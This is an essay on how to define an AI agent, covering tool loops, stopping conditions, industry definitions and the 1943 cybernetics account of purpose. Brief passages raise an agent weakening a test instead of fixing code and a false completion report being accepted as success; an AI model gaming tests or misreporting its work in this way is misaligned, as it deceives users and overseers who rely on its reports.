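# Defining an AI agent as a multi-step system: actions, feedback, stopping rules and the question of intention

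## What an agent definition has to settle

Software engineers now commonly use "AI agent" to mean a language model connected to software that carries out what the model outputs, feeds the results back to it and repeats this until some condition ends the process. With coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, a user describes a change to a program, and the system reads files, edits them and runs tests.

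The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, traces the disagreement to the 1970s. It notes that people now use the word for systems that call tools, systems that pursue a long objective on their own and systems that adapt their behaviour over time. OpenAI's definition stresses independence from the user, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process. Two research groups can therefore publish results about "agents" and have tested quite different things.

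Anyone can check a system's steps, results and stopping rules in a log, so a definition based on them may avoid the question of intention. But people who write such definitions also use words like "action", "goal" and "decides", which come from describing people. It is unclear whether the definition depends on these words or they are only a convenience.

### One run of a coding agent

Anthropic explains its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, with a short example. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file.

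The system that receives this request has several parts. The model is the trained network. It only turns text into further output, so it cannot open a file by itself. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model. It builds the text that the model receives (the context), carries out the actions specified in the model's output and ends the run. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model's output calls for it, such as reading a file. The environment is whatever the tools can read or change, here some files, a command line and a test program.

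The harness sends the model the user's sentence, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, gets three failures, adds the report to the context and calls the model again. The model now outputs a request for the contents of auth.ts and the test file, auth.test.ts, and the harness supplies both. The next output contains two requests, one to edit auth.ts and one to rerun the tests. The harness carries them out in that order, and all three tests pass. The model's last output is a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed. It contains no tool request, so the harness ends the run.

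Each pass through this loop is a step, and the run had four. (Anthropic's word is "turn". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's harness, uses "turn" for the whole stretch from the user's message to the final reply, which may hold hundreds of tool calls.)

The test report is an example of feedback, meaning information about the result of one step that can affect the next. Bolin describes how the harness appends each tool's output to the existing prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. It has to send everything because the model keeps nothing between calls. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison calls language models stateless for this reason. If anything carries an aim from the first step of the run to the fourth, it is either the text that the harness keeps or something that the model reconstructs from that text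 at every call.

If the permission rules forbid an edit, the harness returns a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries another approach or states that it could not proceed. What engineers call an "action" thus has two parts, the model's request and the harness's execution of it, and a request alone does not change the file.

Finally, a stopping condition is the rule that ends a run, whether or not the task is complete. In the example, an output without a tool request ended the loop. Developers can also cap the number of steps or the money spent. Anthropic notes that a cap of two steps would have stopped the same run before the edit. Even without a cap, a run can end before the task is complete because, as Bolin observes, the closing message may be a question to the user.

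### Three things people call the goal

In this run, "goal" can mean the task text (the sentence the user typed), the end condition under which the run stops or counts as a success, or an internal state that guides the system's behaviour towards an outcome.

Writers easily switch between using "goal" to mean a text and using it to mean a condition. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison writes that the user prompts the agent to define a goal, which is a text. In the next sentence, he writes that the agent runs code in a loop until it has met that goal, which is now a condition. This usually does no harm, because whoever wrote the text had the condition in mind.

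The goal stated in a task sometimes differs from the result its grader rewards. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes a case from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In several METR tasks, the stated goal was a score at a given threshold, but the grader, the procedure outside the agent that decides whether a run succeeded, required a score above it. As a result, models that followed the instructions were marked lower than models that ignored the stated goal. In this case, "achieved the goal" could mean either meeting the stated goal or passing the grader.

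A definition also has to distinguish ending from succeeding, because a run can end without passing. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the harness of its Copilot coding agent, describes one signal that marks the end of the loop and another that marks the task as complete. GitHub calls the first mechanical and the second semantic, and the second appears only if the model emits it. When the agent runs unattended and the loop ends without the completion signal, the harness inserts a message in the user's name telling the model that it has not finished, and the loop starts again. Neither signal establishes that the tests pass, so someone has to inspect the environment to find out. For this reason, Anthropic's guide separates the transcript (the record of the run) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight,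 but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Some recent products deliberately combine the task text and the end condition. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text in Codex's goal mode is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion. Claude Code has a similar command. According to Anthropic, each time the loop would otherwise return control to the user, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. This second model runs no commands and opens no files, so it judges only the transcript, and a wrong report there could presumably pass.

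OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* also lists the ways such a run can stop: success, a pause, an interruption, a cleared goal, an exhausted budget or an obstacle that needs the user. Only success is a goal in the everyday sense of a result that somebody wants. OpenAI also requires completion to be judged from files, tests and logs, not from the model's belief that it is probably done. This wording attributes a belief to the model, although the condition is designed not to depend on one.

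Anyone who has the prompt, the harness's configuration and the grader can state the task text and the end condition before the agent takes a step. Attributing an internal state to the agent is different, because that is a claim about the system that could be false.

In the third step, the context held both auth.ts and auth.test.ts, and the model's output was a request to edit auth.ts. Perhaps something in the system represents a correct program and steers the outputs towards it. Perhaps it represents a clean test report instead, and repairing the program was the nearest way to get one. Or perhaps there is no such representation, and the outputs are the kind of text that usually followed such a context in the model's training data. The four steps are consistent with all three accounts, but the accounts predict different behaviour in other circumstances, for instance if weakening the test were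 much easier than repairing the program. This difference matters to users in practice. Anthropic suggests that users writing a goal for Claude Code add constraints on what must not change along the way, for example that no other test file is modified.

Codex's harness stores the task text and gives it to the model again whenever work continues. The stored text is inside the system and affects its outputs, but this doesn't settle whether Codex has an internal goal. As with the sentence the user typed, it is still unclear whether the outputs are organised around what the text describes or around something that merely tends to go with it.

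Published accounts differ on how much intention an agent needs. Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of an agent, and they define it as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A grader can check whether a system achieves an objective, but forming and understanding one concern its internal state. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as tools in a loop to achieve a goal. By "goal" he means that the loop has a stopping condition, and he denies that AI agents can form goals and intentions of their own as humans do. On his view, the systems he calls agents would do badly on the part of Lassiter and Bent's dimension that concerns forming objectives.

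### Some terms from philosophy

An operational definition specifies which observable tests or features decide whether a term applies. For example, if a clinic defines fever as a temperature above 38°C, its nurses can identify a fever without a theory of disease. Such a definition can be clear and still miss part of what people meant by the word.

Intentionality and intention are easy to confuse. Intentionality is the property of being about something. For example, the belief that the shop is shut is about the shop. An intention is a commitment to do something or bring something about, such as a commitment to go to the shop tomorrow. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, fears and memories. A person could therefore accept that some state of a model is about auth.ts and still deny that the model intends to repair the file.

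Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around reaching some outcome. A system that reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles is more goal-directed than one that reaches it only when nothing changes. The term does not imply that the system has a conscious purpose.

The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to protect its queen. Dennett argued that a system needs only to be reliably predictable in this way to have beliefs.

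### The dispute, and three questions to put to a definition

Engineers and evaluators have good reasons to want a definition they can apply without a theory of mind. Willison's reason is that jargon is useful only when the people using it share its meaning. Lassiter and Bent worry about research that nobody can compare or reproduce. Someone writing a harness has to specify when the loop ends, and can do so without deciding whether language models have desires.

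Sceptics suspect that the theory of mind is already present in the vocabulary, and they can cite the companies' own documents. GitHub describes its harness as "purely mechanical" and, in the next sentence, calls the model "the decision-maker for when to stop". Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, by the Claude Code team, defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met. For the most ordinary kind of loop, the condition is that Claude judges the task complete or judges that it needs more context. The team could have given an observable condition instead, namely that the output contains no tool request.

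Engineers would naturally answer that words like "decides" are shorthand. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code explains that "Claude decides" refers to the model doing the reasoning. This usefully places the deciding in the model rather than the harness, but it only replaces one mental word with another. Still, the use of mental words doesn't by itself prove the sceptics right. Network engineers say that a server "refuses" a connection without implying that it has a mind, because they could say it "sends back an error code" and mean the same thing. We can test a definition of an agent by replacing its mental words in the same way and seeing whether its meaning changes.

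Any proposed definition therefore raises three questions: what it counts as an agent and what it leaves out, which of its words presuppose a goal or an intention, and what is lost when other words replace them.

A definition of an AI agent has to include or exclude some awkward cases. One is a fixed script that runs a test suite, tries the next repair from a prepared list and repeats until the tests pass. It has tools, feedback and a stopping condition, but no language model. Another is a chatbot that has a language model but no tools or loop. The reason for including or excluding each should be one that the definition's supporters would accept in other cases.

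The other two questions can be tested on GitHub's statement that the model decides at every turn whether to request more tools or give its final answer. The word "decides" is suspect because the same process can be described without it. The loop continues if an output contains a tool request and ends if it doesn't. Runs stop at the same points under either description, so the neutral one is enough for whoever writes the harness. But it leaves out GitHub's further explanation that the model sees all the earlier results and so can make an informed decision about whether it has enough information. Without a counterpart to that, the neutral description doesn't explain why a run stopped after the third file and not the second. Someone who wants to know whether the agent will stop too early on the next task needs such an explanation, whether or not it turns out to involve a goal.

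## Tools in a loop: the definition engineers use

Willison had been collecting definitions of "agent" for some time, including 211 that he gathered on Twitter and sorted into 13 groups using Google's Gemini model. In September 2025 he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model.

Most of Willison's definition was already in use. In May 2025, he noted that Hannah Moran of Anthropic had told a workshop that agents are "models using tools in a loop". Willison's version also includes a goal, so comparing the two can show what the word "goal" adds.

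### The definition clause by clause

The term "LLM agent" limits the definition to systems that contain a language model. Willison offers the definition as jargon for people who build such systems, and he accepts that others will keep using "agent" to mean travel agents or substitute employees.

He doesn't say which part of the system is the agent, and engineers differ on this. In Moran's version, the agent is the model. When Willison restated his definition in March 2026, he described the agent as the software that calls the model, which is the harness. Bolin also uses "agent" and "harness" for the same thing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "agent" for the whole software system, including one or more models. "The agent has a goal" could therefore be a claim about a trained network, ordinary program code or the two together. Only the two together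 do everything in Willison's definition, because it takes the model to write a request and the harness to run the tool.

"Runs tools" covers both the model's request and the harness's execution of it. Writers often describe the request in mental terms. For example, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* says that Claude's response contains a block of text in a special format "if it plans to invoke a tool". The harness looks for that block, reads the tool's name and arguments from it and runs the tool. It has no access to a plan, so an engineer could build it from a description that didn't mention one.

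"In a loop" means the results go back into the model's context. Some people insist that an agent must also have memory. Willison answers that the earlier steps of the conversation already serve as short-term memory, and that a developer can add long-term memory with extra tools.

That short-term memory has a limit. When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, so a loop can continue after the exact text of its original task is gone. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns developers that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way, and advises them to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

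Willison explains the last clause, "to achieve a goal", as a stopping condition. He considered "a goal set by a user" but decided against it because in products such as Claude Code, one model can already set the goal for another model, which engineers call a sub-agent.

In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```
context = standing instructions + list of tools + task text
steps = 0
repeat:
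    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool request:
        end the run
    for each tool request in output:
        result = execute(request), or a rejection message
        add result to context
    steps = steps + 1
    if steps = limit:
        end the run
```

The word "goal" doesn't appear in the loop's code. The closest thing to a goal is the task text, which the harness copies into the context without interpreting it. The loop would run just as well if that text were a cake recipe or an empty line. Two lines of code can end the run, and neither refers to the task.

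A run can also end at the first output. In one example from OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent receives a question about the capital of the United States. A model can answer that without a tool, so the run would contain no action and no feedback. The definition therefore has to be about how a system is set up, because a particular run may never complete the loop.

### What Willison denies

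Willison dislikes the use of "agent" for software that replaces employees because such software can't be held accountable. He argues that a person can take responsibility for an action and learn from a mistake, whereas it makes no sense to put an AI agent on a performance improvement plan. He adds, as an aside, that AI agents don't form their own goals or intentions, but he gives no argument for this.

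Willison's remark about sub-agents makes the assertion harder to apply. Suppose a user asks for a market report, and the first model writes a task telling a second model to find the board members of certain companies. A model wrote that task. Willison could reply that the first model merely passed on part of what the user wanted, and in this case that seems right. But the reply relies on a difference between passing on a goal and forming one, and his definition doesn't include that difference because it treats a task text the same way whoever or whatever wrote it.

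Willison has also restated a company's definition without the mental words. In May 2025 the French company Mistral described its agents as autonomous systems that can plan, use tools and take actions to achieve specific goals. Willison wrote that this means a system prompt (the standing instructions) plus a bundle of tools running in a loop. His translation is better than the original for a programmer who wants to know what the product contains. But it omits "plan", the only word that would help a customer judge whether the product can break an unfamiliar job into parts.

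### Hykes's version, and OpenAI's

In June 2025 Solomon Hykes, the creator of the software-packaging system Docker, defined an agent without mentioning a goal: "An AI agent is an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop." Willison (2025) called this the best definition he had seen, partly because it joined the loop to an older textbook idea of an agent as something that acts in an environment.

Hykes's slide also had a diagram. An arrow labelled "Action" runs from the model call to the environment, and one labelled "Feedback" runs back. Dotted arrows lead from a human to the model call and from the model call to a box labelled "Stop". The human's arrow is unlabelled. It could carry a task, but the loop of action and feedback is complete without a task.

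The omission suits Hykes's purpose. According to cto4ai's *aiewf2025 my day 2 highlights*, a blogger's notes on the conference, he had adapted a slide of Anthropic's to open a talk called "Containing Agent Chaos". Anyone who wants to keep a program from deleting the wrong files needs to know what it can reach and whether its effects can accumulate, but not whether it is trying to delete them. Even "wrecking" describes an effect and doesn't require intent, since a storm can wreck a pier. The most loaded term left in the diagram may be "feedback", because scientists and philosophers have argued since 1943 about whether error-correcting feedback already amounts to purpose.

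OpenAI's definition includes neither a loop nor tools. An October 2025 press pack, which Willison (2025) quoted with some irritation, describes an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". OpenAI's practical guide has nearly the same sentence, with "accomplish tasks" in place of "do work".

"Independently" can be understood through Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy, which is the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement. An evaluator can count how often a system needs approval, advice or rescue. By this measure, a coding agent that asks permission before every edit has little independence, however capable it is. It would still fully count as an agent under Willison's definition, because a rejected or delayed request is part of the loop.

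"On behalf of the user" is harder to replace. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI system, so "in response to a user's request" might work. But a system that deletes all my mail when I ask for a tidier inbox has responded to my request and hardly acted on my behalf, because the original phrase implies some fit with what I wanted. OpenAI seems to have that fit in mind, because its guide defines a workflow as the steps needed to meet "the user's goal". The definition therefore does contain an intention, but it is the user's, and the machine need not have one.

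The guide also lists an agent's core characteristics, including that it "recognizes when a workflow is complete" and can correct its actions if necessary. A system can recognise that a job is complete only if it really is, so this requires more than a loop that ends. On a strict reading, a system that often stopped too early would not be an agent. OpenAI more likely means that a good agent usually stops at the right point, in which case the definition includes a standard of quality among its conditions for being an agent.

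### How a run ends

Willison's gloss puts a lot of weight on the stopping condition, and there are several kinds of it.

Under the simplest stopping rule, a run ends when the model's output contains no further tool request. Anthropic's harness labels such a run "success", with the explanation that Claude finished the task normally. Developers are supposed to check this label to learn whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. But the harness has detected only an output without a tool request, so a false report that a bug is fixed would get the same label as a true one. None of the five labels Anthropic lists is for refusals. Developers have to check a separate field to learn whether the model declined the task, so a refusal could presumably be labeled "success" too.

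In a variant from OpenAI's kit for building agents, the developer defines a special tool for the final output, and the run ends when the model requests it. The developer then gets an answer in the right format, though it may still be wrong.

The harness can also end a run when it reaches a budget of steps or money, regardless of what the model has written. Anthropic sets no limit by default but recommends a budget for agents in real use, since an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Its harness labels these endings as errors, though the task may be done by then. With a limit of three steps, the pseudo-code above would end the auth.ts run right after the tests passed, before the model reported anything.

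A budget is mechanical only if the harness does the counting. Users of Claude Code's goal command can write "or stop after 20 turns" into the condition. According to Anthropic, Claude then reports its progress against that clause, and the second model that checks the condition judges from the conversation whether 20 turns have passed.

The third kind of ending depends on a check outside the model that does the work. Claude Code lets users attach a check that runs each time the agent would otherwise stop. The check can be a script, such as one that runs the tests and reads the result, or a question to another model. The goal command uses another model. If that model finds that the condition is not yet met, it also returns a reason, which the harness passes on as guidance for the next turn.

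After every failed attempt, an account of what is still missing enters the context, so the condition shapes the steps as well as ending the loop. Someone who says that the system is working towards the condition is therefore describing a real connection between the condition and the steps, although that connection depends on the harness and a second model.

Finally, a person can interrupt the loop, and for some loops this is the normal ending. In its guide to loops, Anthropic describes scheduled routines, such as one that looks for new bug reports every hour. Each task exits when its goal is met, but the routine runs until the user turns it off. The routine has a purpose in the everyday sense but no stopping condition of its own, the reverse of what Willison's gloss suggests.

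### Why a stopping condition can't replace a goal

A capped run can end before the tests pass. An agent could also pass the tests, keep tidying the code and make the tests fail again before stopping.

Steps can lead towards or away from a goal, whereas a stopping condition only determines whether a run continues or ends. If we took Willison's gloss literally, an LLM agent would be something that runs tools in a loop until a stopping condition holds. Reaching the twentieth step would then be a goal of every run capped at 20 steps, and if the user pressed Ctrl+C, the interruption would be another goal. People don't use the word "goal" this way, and neither does Willison. In his advice on designing loops, he tells programmers to find a clear goal and tools that can "iterate towards that goal".

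A definition can easily name a success condition separately from the stopping condition. OpenAI advises users of Codex to name "one objective and one stopping condition" for each long task. In another guide, it says that a strong goal usually defines six things, including the outcome, the evidence that would prove it, what must not get worse along the way and how Codex should choose what to try after each attempt. A definition can refer to all of these without making any claim about what happens inside the model.

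Practitioners have come to a similar view from experience with loops that run unattended. *The Great Loops Debate* (Howe, Horthy and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a conference discussion, argues that a useful loop needs verifiable goals, meaningful feedback and an engineer who still owns the result, as well as persistence. Evaluators measure how often loops finish without succeeding.

Defining an agent by its tools, loop, success condition and stopping condition also leaves out whether it directs its actions toward the goal. Suppose two agents have the same tools, task text and test. One reads the error message and edits the function that caused it, while the other makes arbitrary edits until the test happens to pass. If both succeed within the budget, the definition fits them equally well. Willison might not mind, since he calls coding agents brute-force tools for finding solutions. But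 someone choosing between the two for a harder problem would want to know the difference, and the word "goal" was one way of expressing it.

### Who chooses the next step

A second group of definitions is based on whether the model controls how a task is done. Anthropic published *Building effective agents* in December 2024, and Willison (2024), in a blog note with the same title, praised Anthropic for defining the word at the start and keeping to the definition. Anthropic calls everything in this area an agentic system and divides such systems into two types. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish the task. Anthropic has since updated its post with newer models as examples but kept the distinction. The post also describes agents more plainly as typically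 just models using tools in a loop based on feedback from the environment.

"Direct" and "control" suggest that somebody is in charge. LangChain's *Agent Architecture*, from a company that makes software for building agents, says more simply that an agent starts when the model chooses the next step. "Chooses" is still a mental word, but its meaning here can be stated without one. In an agent, the step that the harness executes next depends on the model's output, whereas in a fixed sequence it is the same whatever the model outputs. To tell which kind a system is, one can change only the model's output and see whether the harness does something different.

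In the auth.ts run, a different output from the model would have changed what the harness did next. If the second output had been a request to search the web, the harness would have searched the web, provided the permission rules allowed it. By contrast, a program that always asks a model for an outline, then asks it to write the document and then saves the file will follow the same steps whatever the outline contains, although the quality of the document still depends on the model.

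So "the model decides" can be restated as "the next executed step depends on the model's output". This is an adequate description of the harness's side, and anyone can test it. It also exposes wording that claims too much. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, describes agents as having "dynamic control over their decision-making processes". Taken literally, this means that agents control how their decisions come about, but nothing in the loop gives them that control. The output affects which tool runs next and what the next context contains, but it doesn't alter the model.

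This kind of dependence comes in degrees, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and publishes software for using them, has made it the basis of a scale. Its *smolagents documentation* defines agents as programs in which the outputs of language models control the workflow, and describes agency as a spectrum. Its *Agents Course documentation* lists the levels, each with a line of sample code.

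| Stars | What the model's output affects | Name | What the sample code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in the program's flow | Simple processor | Processes the output in a fixed way |
| 1 | Basic control flow | Router | Takes path A or path B |
| 2 | Which function runs | Tool caller | Runs the function, with the arguments, that the output specifies |
| 3 | Whether the program continues | Multi-step agent | Executes another step for as long as the output calls for one |
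| 3 | Whether another agentic workflow starts | Multi-agent | Starts a second agent if the output triggers it |

Willison's loop belongs in the fourth row. The definition behind the scale is the cleanest of those engineers use, because "control" here means an effect on program flow that a reader can find in the code. (The sample code itself has names like "llm_decision" and "llm_should_continue", but a programmer could rename them without changing what the program does.)

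Some systems that count as agents on Hugging Face's scale are workflows by Anthropic's definition. In Anthropic's evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call produces a result and another assesses it, repeatedly. In its example of a complex search, the evaluator decides whether further searches are warranted, so a model's output controls whether the program continues. Hugging Face gives such a program three stars and calls it an agent. Anthropic calls it a workflow, presumably because a programmer has fixed the order of producing and assessing. Anthropic also counts the orchestrator pattern as a workflow, even though a central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand. LangChain's threshold is lower than either, since even a router qualifies by selecting the next step.

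These companies agree about which parts of the program depend on the model, but differ over how much must depend on it for the program to count as an agent. A report on an "agent" could avoid this problem by stating which steps the model's output selects and which are fixed in the code.

How much a model controls the flow of a program is also separate from how much its tools can do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has only a calculator and works in the background all day without supervision. They rate it high in autonomy but low in agency because it can do so little. Hugging Face would give it three stars for agency if the model's output determined whether the calculations continued.

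The disagreement comes from their definition of agency as the capacity to formulate an intention and carry it out. In a footnote they concede that some people deny that artificial agents can have true intentions, and they say they use "intention" broadly to mean an impetus to action. That sense is broad enough to cover a thermostat, since a low reading is an impetus to switch on the heating. Their comparison of agents doesn't depend on intention anyway. The calculator agent has low agency because of its list of tools, which one can read without settling what the model intends.

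### Four awkward cases

With these replacements, the engineers' definition does not need to mention a goal. A language model's output selects the next step, software executes it and adds the result to the model's next context, and this repeats until a stopping condition is met. Whether this definition is adequate depends on which systems it counts as agents.

A polling script checks a server every five minutes and stops when a job has finished. It has a clear success condition and, like a script that works through a prepared list of repairs, lacks only a language model to meet the engineers' definition. A web crawler is a stronger candidate because its next step depends heavily on what it has found. It fetches a page, adds the page's links to a queue and fetches the next page, until the queue is empty or it reaches a limit. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody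 can predict the number of steps or fix the path in advance, and a crawler's path fits that description rather well.

Engineers can exclude both programs by requiring a language model. This is a reasonable way to limit the subject, since Willison is defining an "LLM agent", but it is a weak reason for the exclusion because it considers what a system contains and ignores what it does. A better reason is that somebody wrote the crawler's rule for choosing the next page, and anyone can read it in the code, whereas nobody wrote a rule connecting three failing tests to a request for auth.ts. The model learned that connection in training. Applied consistently, this reason would also admit a robot whose movements come from a trained network with no language in it, which many people would welcome. Some would regret that it also excludes a chess program with handwritten rules.

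Engineers can also add a model to a polling script. Anthropic suggests a command that makes Claude check a proposed code change every five minutes, address reviewers' comments and fix failing tests. When there are no comments or failing tests, this system may do nothing that the script wouldn't do without a model. The definition still includes it, and I think that is right by its supporters' standards, because the model's output can select any of the tools if a comment arrives.

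A random generator is a harder case for the goal-free definition. If it replaced the model in the same harness and picked tools and arguments by chance, the next executed step would depend completely on its output, so it would fit the translation of "directs". Requiring a language model helps less than before. Developers can usually adjust how random a model's outputs are, and one could imagine a setting at which the requests are still valid but have almost nothing to do with the context. The goal-free definition would wrongly admit that system because it has a language model, tools, a loop and a limit.

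The definition should also require the output to depend on the feedback, in addition to the step depending on the output. One can test this by replacing the report of three failing tests with a report that all tests passed and checking whether the likely next requests change. With the random generator, they don't. The definition still doesn't require a goal, because the added condition is only that different results lead to different outputs.

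It isn't quite enough for different results to produce different steps. A program could convert the latest result into a number by some arbitrary formula and use the number to pick the next tool. Its steps would reliably depend on its results, but it would still be aimless. To exclude it, the definition has to require that feedback make the steps better in some respect. An evaluator could run the system many times with true results and many times with results taken from unrelated runs, and check whether the true ones raise the rate of success. They wouldn't help a program that used an arbitrary formula. This requirement works, but it needs a success condition, which brings somebody's goal back into the definition, though only as a test that people chose and applied from outside.

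The definitions therefore disagree most about the last case, a model that loops without a task. The harness supplies the standing instructions, the tools and an empty task text, and it ends the run after at most 50 steps. Hykes's definition counts this as an agent, and for his purposes it should, since a model with command-line access can do damage whether or not anyone has asked it for something. Willison's sentence seems to exclude it, but his explanation of the sentence includes it because the loop has a stopping condition. OpenAI's definition excludes it because it has no user to act for. The test with true and false results can't be applied until someone defines success.

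The definition could require a task text, which is easy to check, but even "do whatever you like" would satisfy it. If it required a success condition instead, the same model, harness and tools would become an agent when a user typed a request and stop being one when the user deleted it. That is workable for evaluators, who only test systems on tasks, but less convenient for anyone who wants to know what the system tends to do by itself. Without a task, any consistent direction in the 50 steps would have to come from the model's training, the standing instructions or what the tools returned, and such a run would challenge Willison's denial more than the repair of auth.ts does.

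## Feedback as purpose: the 1943 proposal and its critics

The engineers' definition could exclude aimless programs only with a success condition that people applied from outside. An older proposal puts the goal inside the system without assuming that the system has a mind. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that some machines have purposes of their own because the gap between their present state and a final state controls what they do. ("Teleology" means explanation by ends or purposes.) Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

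### How the paper sorts behaviour

Rosenblueth and his co-authors studied only an object's inputs and outputs, not how it is built. They called any change in an object relative to its surroundings "behaviour" and then narrowed this broad class step by step.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone and a bird soaring on the wind are both passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

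Many machines fail this test. A roulette wheel is designed to be random. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. People can aim a gun or fire it at random, so the goal isn't part of how the gun works. But a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship has a goal built into how it works, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

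"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal change it while it is under way. They do in a target-seeking torpedo, and the paper reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify, because it is too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the snake's eye to its muscles in time to correct it. The paper also separates teleological behaviour that involves prediction from behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target is harder still, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

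The classification applies to both animals and machines, but it still uses mental terms. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" bases the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity. It argues that someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. The paper acknowledges that its definition of purposeful behaviour is vague and therefore "operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful.

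"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claims precision only for teleological behaviour, which it equates with behaviour under negative feedback, and this narrower claim is the one worth testing. It also avoids the old objection that teleology seems to make a later event the cause of an earlier one, because a torpedo guided by feedback corrects its course in response to its present error.

### A thermostat in numbers

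The 1943 paper distinguishes two senses in which engineers used "feedback". In the broad sense, part of a device's output returns as input, as in an amplifier whose returned signal adds to the original one. In the narrow sense, which is negative feedback, the margin of error relative to a goal controls the device's behaviour.

Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C gives the heater 500 watts for every degree the room is below that temperature. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose 500 watts warms the room by half a degree in ten minutes and no heat escapes.

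| Minutes | Reading | Error (20 minus reading) | Heater output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.00°C | 3.00 | 1,500 W |
| 10 | 18.50°C | 1.50 | 750 W |
| 20 | 19.25°C | 0.75 | 375 W |

If someone now opens a window and the reading drops to 16, the error becomes 4 and the output becomes 2,000 watts, even though nobody wrote a rule about windows.

The thermostat needs a reference value, here 20, because a reading of 17 is neither too cold nor too warm by itself. It also needs to compare the reading with the reference, here by subtraction, to determine whether to heat. And its output has to reduce the error. A heater that ran harder as the room got warmer would also have feedback, but it would be positive feedback, as in an amplifier.

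Even a system with all of these can fail. If the device could cool as well as heat and responded five times as strongly, the room would go from 17 degrees to 24.5, then to 13.25 and then above 30. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a light-seeking machine that overshoots in this way with patients who have a damaged cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient still meant to drink, so failing to reach a goal is not evidence that there was no goal. *The Things We Do*, a later book on purposeful behaviour, notes that "purpose" appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* only for this disorder, "purpose tremor".

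In *Terminology of purposive behavior*, the control theorist Bill Powers (1993) argued that words like "purpose", "goal" and "intention" all allude to one concept, which control theory calls the reference signal. This is an unusually concrete replacement for a mental word, since anyone can point to the dial that sets a thermostat's target temperature. But it leaves out what the target is about. If I hold a candle next to the sensor, the heating stops and the room stays cold. The sensor reading has reached the set point, but the person who set it wanted a warm room.

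### Which objections survive

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed objections by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

Some objections concern the paper's definitions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a motionless object "behaves" if other things move around it. This is true but does little harm, because the 1943 paper had already conceded that the word was too broad without further restrictions, and a motionless object isn't active. He also objected that the paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. This objection is more damaging, because almost everything ends up in some relation to something. For example, a car that runs out of petrol ends its journey in a definite position relative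 to the nearest tree. The requirement of negative feedback excludes this case, however, because no margin of error relative to the tree controlled the car. The objection therefore weakens the definition of "purposeful" much more than that of "teleological".

Taylor also restated negative feedback without the word "goal", as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it indirectly and opposing whatever it is doing. This restatement leaves out the reference value, the value that feedback holds a system to, so it does not show that feedback needs no goal. For example, a car on a dirt road may raise dust that clogs its air filter and slows it down. This fits Taylor's wording, but the dust is not holding the car to any particular speed.

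His deeper doubt was whether anyone can identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with some exasperation that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. One of their examples, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car following a man. They held that the analysis of the car's behaviour would be essentially the same whether a human or a mechanism was driving.

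The 1943 proposal is a good answer to anyone who simply reserves purpose for living things, but it doesn't let an observer identify what the purpose is. A bodyguard and an assassin could follow the same man at the same distance for an hour, and an observer couldn't tell from that behavior which one meant to protect him.

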